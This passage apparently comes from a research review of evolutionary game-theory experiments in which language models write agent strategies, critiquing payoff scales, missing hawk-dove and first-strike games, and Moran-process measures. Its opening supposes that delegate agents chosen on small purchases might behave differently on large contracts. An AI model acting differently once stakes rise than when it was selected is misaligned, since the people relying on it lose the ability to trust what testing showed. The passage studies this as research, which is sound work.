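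Han and colleagues did not copy winning strategies in their games, but their finding affects how to read the experiments that did. A strategy that wins at payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 may not be the one the same model would write for a dispute over thousands of dollars. Agents that act for people could therefore be selected for how they handle small purchases, then behave differently when entrusted with large contracts. The simple remedy is to repeat each selection experiment at several payoff scales, which would also show whether a takeover by one type depends on the game itself or on the size of its payoffs.

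### Missing injuries and first strikes

None of the seven studies uses a hawk-dove game or a game in which an agent can disable another before it responds. Most use prisoner's dilemmas or games about shared resources, where the incentives differ from those of a fight. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the best reply to a defector is to defect, which earns 1 instead of 0, so defectors can take over a population completely. In the running example, the best reply to a hawk is to give way, which earns 0 instead of −3, so hawks should stop spreading at 40% of the population.

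The collective-risk game comes closest to the hawk-dove game. With two players, a contributor would earn 2, a player that let the other contribute would earn 3, and each would earn 1 if neither contributed. Each player would then do best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the hawk-dove game, and free-riders would settle at half the population. But the experiment used groups of 4 and 64. In a single round with a randomly formed group of four, a free-rider earns more on average than a contributor, whatever the share of contributors in the population, because one player's contribution too rarely decides whether the group reaches the threshold.

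A hawk-dove version would also need a different measure of success. The Moran experiments end when only one type is left, and the result recorded is which type survived. In a game whose stable outcome is a mixture, one type would still eventually die out by chance in a population of twelve, and that result would leave out the long period of coexistence beforehand. The average share of hawks over time would be a better measure.

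The populations would also have to include doves, agents that always give in. Models asked for cooperative strategies mostly write ones that retaliate, so existing experiments provide little evidence about markets in which most delegates are doves. Researchers could create doves by instructing some agents never to retaliate, and could vary their number to see when hawks begin to gain an advantage.

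The tournament with a 25% chance of another round is the nearest substitute for an experiment on first strikes, since the victim of a defection usually could not respond. But a defector in that tournament could not choose a moment when its opponent was helpless, and the match was equally likely to end for either side. A preemptor gains its advantage by preventing the other side from responding. An experiment could reproduce this by letting a successful first move remove the opponent's next turns with probability 1 − s.
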